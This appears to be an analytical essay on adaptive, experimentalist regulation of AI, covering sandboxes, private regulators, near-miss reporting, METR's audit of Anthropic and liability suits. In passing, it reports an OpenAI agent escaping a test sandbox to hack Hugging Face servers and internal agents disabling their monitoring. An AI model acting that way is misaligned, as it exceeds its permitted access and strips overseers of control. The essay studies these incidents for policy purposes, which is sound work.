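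The economic case for sandboxes starts with the information that companies, regulators and customers lack. Suppose a company builds software that ranks job applicants. The company does not know exactly what the regulator will accept as fair, and the regulator does not know how the software treats different groups of applicants. Employers cannot easily tell whether a product was made carefully, so they may not pay extra for one that was, and rejected applicants suffer much of the harm from mistakes. In a sandbox, the company and the regulator can agree on a fairness test, run it on realistic data and correct the software before it goes on sale. The regulator also learns which tests are useful and can apply that knowledge to other companies.

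Sandboxes may also help small firms. Renda and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a company with up to 50 employees and €10 million in turnover could pay as much as €300,000 to make one high-risk system comply with the Act. Small firms get free and priority access to the EU's AI sandboxes.

The same closeness between company and regulator creates risks. The regulator may come to rely on the company's expertise and adopt its view of the problem. Countries may also offer lenient terms to attract firms, and a company can advertise its participation as proof of safety even if the tests were superficial.

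The best-known results come from finance. Cornelli and colleagues found that British firms raised 15% more capital after entering the financial regulator's sandbox, and became 50% more likely to raise any. Investors evidently valued participation, but these figures do not show whether customers were safer or the rules improved. The benefit may also be smaller for AI. A financial start-up often cannot trade without a licence, so a temporary exemption is valuable. A company can already put an AI system on the EU market without a sandbox if it complies with the Act.

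There is less evidence from AI sandboxes. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) calls Spain a pioneer of nationwide sandboxes but says it is too early to judge their success. The 2026 amendments introduced more sandboxes, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

To see how such supervision could work, suppose a state runs a trial in which one company's AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

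The first stage would directly compare the system's choices with a physician's judgement, at little risk to patients. But 100 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If the system made a serious error for one patient in every 100, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100. The later reviews therefore matter, although patients may already have started treatment by then.

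Such a trial would have the goal and some of the discretion of an experimentalist regime, but no peer review, because no other prescriber would have to compare results with the company or question its methods. Revision would be partial at best, because supervision would loosen according to how many patients the system had treated rather than how often the physician had disagreed with it. The state could add peer review by admitting a second company to treat the same condition and requiring both to explain the differences in their results.

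### Three designs for adaptive regulation

Three recent proposals would build more learning into AI regulation. In all three, government sets the broad goals, but they differ on who should turn those goals into technical requirements and who should check the results.

Schrepel would leave most of this work to public bodies. He starts with how ChatGPT disrupted the drafting of the AI Act. The 2021 draft sorted systems by purpose, but the same general-purpose model can help diagnose an illness or write a story. Broad wording could not solve this, because the categories no longer fitted. Legislators could add a separate chapter for these models in time only because they had not yet adopted the Act. Schrepel concludes that a law needs an orderly way to replace its basic assumptions.

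Schrepel would separate the parts of a law that regulators can update quickly from those that need a legislature's consent, and collect machine-readable data from companies. He would also add more ways to start a review. For example, governments representing at least 35% of the EU's population could demand one, and a set number of harmful incidents would trigger one automatically. At each scheduled review, regulators would have to propose a change or explain why the rule should stay as it is. A permanent expert body for each law would keep a public record of what had changed and why. This would supply much of the comparison that the AI Act lacks. But Schrepel warns that even good monitoring cannot detect useful products that companies never built because of the rules.

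Carvão and colleagues designed their Dynamic Governance Model for the United States, where they counted 150 AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress, none of which became law. Government and industry would write AI standards together, with academics and civil society groups taking part. Independent auditors would check companies against the standards, while legislatures, agencies and courts would decide who is liable when something goes wrong. Lessons from audits and enforcement would shape the next version of the standards.

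Large companies could write the standards to suit themselves. To guard against this, Carvão and colleagues propose balanced membership, public consultation, a waiting period before regulators can take industry jobs, and expiry dates for policies. They also want independent auditors, citing product-safety certification and financial accounting as models. They acknowledge that critics have accused certifiers of conflicts of interest and lax standards.

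In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) doubt that more open procedures would be enough. They argue that engineers in private standards bodies should not decide questions such as what counts as discrimination, because these are political and legal choices. But they think governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI directly. They propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, from which AI companies would have to buy regulatory services. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and would risk losing their licences if they failed to achieve the outcomes. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that such a system would presumably regulate.

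Hadfield and Clark's main example is the risk that someone could use an advanced AI model to help make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed private regulator to try to defeat the model's safeguards. A government expert group would judge whether the regulator's tests justified high confidence that the model would not help such an attacker. The group would apply a general principle at first and could add more precise requirements as it learned. That principle resembles a framework goal whose meaning develops in use, with the private regulators as the local units.

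The main difference from experimentalist governance is that private regulators compete. Under peer review, a regulator that finds a better test explains it to the others, whereas a private regulator that sells its test has a reason to keep it secret. The government could revoke the licences of poor performers, but the remaining regulators would not necessarily learn from one another. A licensing authority could correct this by requiring them to share information about serious failures and the methods that detected them.

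Competition between private regulators could also weaken standards. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) discuss the fear of a "race to the bottom", in which AI companies choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because all of them would have to meet the government's requirements. This answer is stronger for self-driving cars, where the government can count accidents, than for biological weapons, where it has to judge the quality of the tests before any attack happens.

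## Does AI meet the conditions the model needs?

AI seems to involve the kind of uncertainty that experimentalist governance is meant for. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that neither engineers nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause. They make two recommendations that are hard to combine. Governments should keep revising their rules, because no set of rules can anticipate every case. But they should also be ready to act early, with little information, because by the time they understand a fast-spreading harm it may be too late to stop it. Closing borders, for example, does most to slow a pandemic at the start, when a government knows least about the disease.

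The need to act early supports fixed limits or a licence that a developer must obtain before releasing a system, while the need to keep revising supports provisional rules. Licensing is difficult under uncertainty because the licensing authority has to know which tests would show that a system is safe. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015; journal version 2018) gives an example from medicine. Drug trials are often too short to reveal long-term effects, and they leave out people with other illnesses who will later take the drug. After serious incidents between 2004 and 2007, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration the power to require further studies of drugs it had already approved. Even with strict licensing, regulators therefore need a way to learn from what happens after approval.

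### Learning before a disaster

One objection to regulating AI by trial and revision is that some errors cannot be reversed. A school can drop a curriculum that fails, but if someone used an AI model to help release a dangerous pathogen, better rules afterwards would not undo the deaths. Kolt and colleagues warn that failures can also spread between connected systems, for example from an AI system that controls a water supply to other AI systems whose data centres need that water for cooling. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's models separately.

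Sabel and colleagues studied industries where disasters do so much harm that companies have to learn from near misses instead. A company first submits a plan that identifies the hazards, the precautions and the tests that will show whether the precautions work. Because any plan will miss something, the company must also report failures that could have led to a catastrophe, trace their causes and correct them. The regulator makes sure that others facing the same danger hear of it, and that designers of the next generation of equipment take account of it.

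An American nuclear plant must meet demanding licensing requirements before it opens. Once it is running, its operator reports every potentially dangerous event to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which warns all the other operators, and peer reviewers check how they respond. US airlines rely on reports from staff. Under a programme that began in 1997, employees who report departures from procedure can expect lenient treatment. Representatives of the airline, the union and the regulator then agree on what to correct, and the regulator decides if they cannot agree.

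Plans seem to become less effective over time without reports. Massachusetts and 13 other states required companies to plan how they would use and produce fewer toxic chemicals. According to Sabel and colleagues, a study by Bennear found that this planning cut toxic releases by 30%, but only for the first six years. An AI developer's safety plan could also become less effective if nobody compared it with later incidents.

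Norway's offshore oil industry shows that a respected regulator can also fail to spread lessons. The Norwegian government's *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry* explains that companies choose the detailed solutions themselves, which encourages innovation but depends on mutual trust. When Sabel and colleagues wrote, Norway had not had a rig disaster since 1980, but the Snorre A platform had come close to one in November 2004. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico, gas rose to a platform in the Gullfaks field, and only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe.

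Sabel and colleagues found that similar failures to manage information lay behind the two Norwegian incidents. The regulator had dealt with each operator separately and concentrated on risks it could model in advance, so companies did not learn enough from one another. The environmental group Bellona (2013) reported calls for stricter control and more systematic sanctions.

AI has already had near misses. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI announced the break-in and says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. A nuclear operator would have to do much the same,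 but its regulator would also warn other operators, and reviewers would check how those operators responded. OpenAI's reports did not by themselves require other developers to look for the same weakness.

AI differs from these older industries in several ways that weaken the comparison, although this is an inference from Sabel and colleagues' account, not a point they make about AI. They note that the United States has very few types of reactor and built almost all of them before 1974, so a fault in one plant is a good guide to faults in others. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new one may fail differently. AI agents may also interfere with the systems that monitor them, which a gas leak cannot do. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The harm may also reach further.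 The worst offshore disaster, the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, killed 167 people on one platform, but a pathogen could spread around the world.

Regulators could therefore treat reversible and irreversible harms differently. If software that ranks job applicants turns out to be unfair, a regulator can change the rules and the employer can reconsider or compensate the people it rejected. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, regulators should first set a fixed limit or require a licence, and they can use near misses to improve the tests.

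### Can the rules keep up?

Regulators may learn the right lesson too late. FrontierMath is a hard mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of the test in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The rise took 14 months. At least one of the AI Act's annual reviews would have fallen within that period, but many of the Act's provisions are reviewed only every four years. Legislators also need time to act on a review. The first amendments to the Act took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force.

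The scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI revised the test between the two dates. Skill at mathematics is also not a measure of danger, and progress in number theory does not make a rule about software for screening job applicants obsolete.

Still, the experimentalist method needs agreed measures of progress, and this one stopped being useful in little more than a year. Once a model solves nearly every problem, the test can no longer show whether the next model is better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Progress can be hard to predict as well. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected FrontierMath problems to resist AI for several years, but that OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of them when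 earlier models had managed 2%.

This makes a fixed calendar a poor basis for reviews. Schrepel proposes an automatic review after a set number of harmful incidents, which would help but would miss a dangerous new ability that had not yet harmed anyone. Regulators could also name in advance the test results that would reopen a rule. Kolt and colleagues found this missing from several prominent AI frameworks, which allow for change without specifying what information should lead to it. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would have to learn before it added a use to the Act's high-risk list.

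Fixed limits become outdated too. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the AI Act, covers fewer dangerous models as developers learn to build capable ones with less computation. When regulators fall behind, provisional rules leave the product on sale and the public exposed to the risk, whereas a licence requirement makes the developer and its customers wait. Slow regulators are therefore a good reason to require a licence where the harm would be irreversible. Where mistakes are easy to correct, waiting for a licence could keep useful products off the market for little benefit.

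### What outsiders can check

Peer review also depends on reliable reports. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had an unusual opportunity to check Anthropic's reports in 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

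Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research explained roughly 80% of the increase. If the pace has doubled, regulators have another reason to hurry, because a review every two years would span about as much progress at Anthropic as one every four years did before.

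Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered, but it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

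METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but many readers would have imagined a much smaller number. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

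On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expectations about future models, not observations of current ones. The timing does not show whether METR's work influenced the decision.

An outside evaluator with good access can evidently find problems that the public would miss. Earlier in the year, for example, METR (2026) judged the evidence in Anthropic's February report too weak to support its conclusion. Among other faults, the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had since become available.

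However, METR is an auditor, not a peer in Sabel and Zeitlin's sense. Because of the redactions, OpenAI and Google cannot learn how Anthropic measured its progress or use their own experience to challenge the method. A public authority could at least demand the full evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A regular reporting duty would suit the experimentalist model better than a single subpoena, because reviewers need comparable reports from several developers.

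### A few rivals as peers

Only a few companies develop the most advanced models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, which shows that a shared review is possible. But with only four companies to compare, it is hard to tell whether one had fewer incidents because of its methods, its models or luck.

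Rivalry is a greater obstacle than the small number of developers. Sabel and colleagues point out that companies have a common interest in avoiding disasters that would damage all their reputations. But capable companies may not want to reveal their techniques to competitors, and weaker ones may not want to expose their faults. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the METR redactions on similar grounds. Such secrecy also weakens polyarchy, because even though no developer can dictate the rules alone, each can obstruct the comparison by withholding evidence about its own models.

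Companies that want to cooperate face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

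The suit concerns a slowdown, not an exchange of safety reports. A developer that warns a rival about a hole in a test environment does not restrict what either of them sells. Even so, cautious lawyers may advise companies to tell one another less. Nuclear operators avoid much of this problem because they report to the regulator, which sends out the warnings. An AI regulator could also remove commercial details from reports and send out warnings, so developers would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

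Peers are easier to find among the organisations that use AI. Many hospitals, banks and employers use the same few models for similar tasks, and they can compare results without helping a rival build a better model. National regulators can also compare how they supervise these uses. Experimentalist governance therefore seems to fit the everyday uses of AI better than the development of the most advanced models.

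### What would make developers cooperate?

A penalty default would have to leave developers worse off for staying silent than for sharing what they know. Sabel and colleagues observe that liability for harm, which economists tend to favour, did not achieve the expected results in Norway, where oil operators were already strictly liable. Liability for damage gives a company little reason to report a near miss that harmed nobody. It is also a weak threat in the worst cases, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

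California is testing a broader form of liability. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Boone reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a "public nuisance" and misleading the public about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. According to Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, he began with an investigation and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

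The suit partly resembles a penalty default. A judge is unlikely to know how to design a secure test environment, so developers may prefer to work out better rules themselves rather than risk a clumsy court order. But a penalty default must also let those who share information avoid the penalty, and the suit may instead discourage sharing. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including the report about agents that disabled monitoring, and other developers could conclude that it is safer to publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so hiding an incident could be risky too. A law could make the incentive clearer by punishing concealment and treating prompt reports leniently, as the airline programme does.

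A settlement might come closer to the experimentalist model. General Motors took a decade to identify a dangerous interaction between its airbags and faulty ignition switches. It then agreed to send the US road safety regulator monthly reports on its efforts to fix its system for detecting such errors. OpenAI could accept a similar duty, but if it were the only company reporting to one state, there would still be no peers to compare it with.

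Licensing is a more direct threat. A government could refuse a licence to any developer that did not report incidents and submit to peer review, even without knowing which safety methods were best. The licence could also remain provisional. Norway's offshore regulator issues only an "acknowledgement of compliance", which lets a company operate but does not endorse its methods or reduce its liability.

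Losing access to a market as large as the EU's would also hurt companies, but the threat works only if they believe the EU would carry it out. The EU's decision to postpone the high-risk rules may have made the threat less credible. A ban on sales also would not cover systems that a developer uses only internally, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. A licence that applied only at release would have the same gap. To close it, the government would have to supervise training, testing and internal use, which would require much more intrusive powers than deciding what a company may sell.
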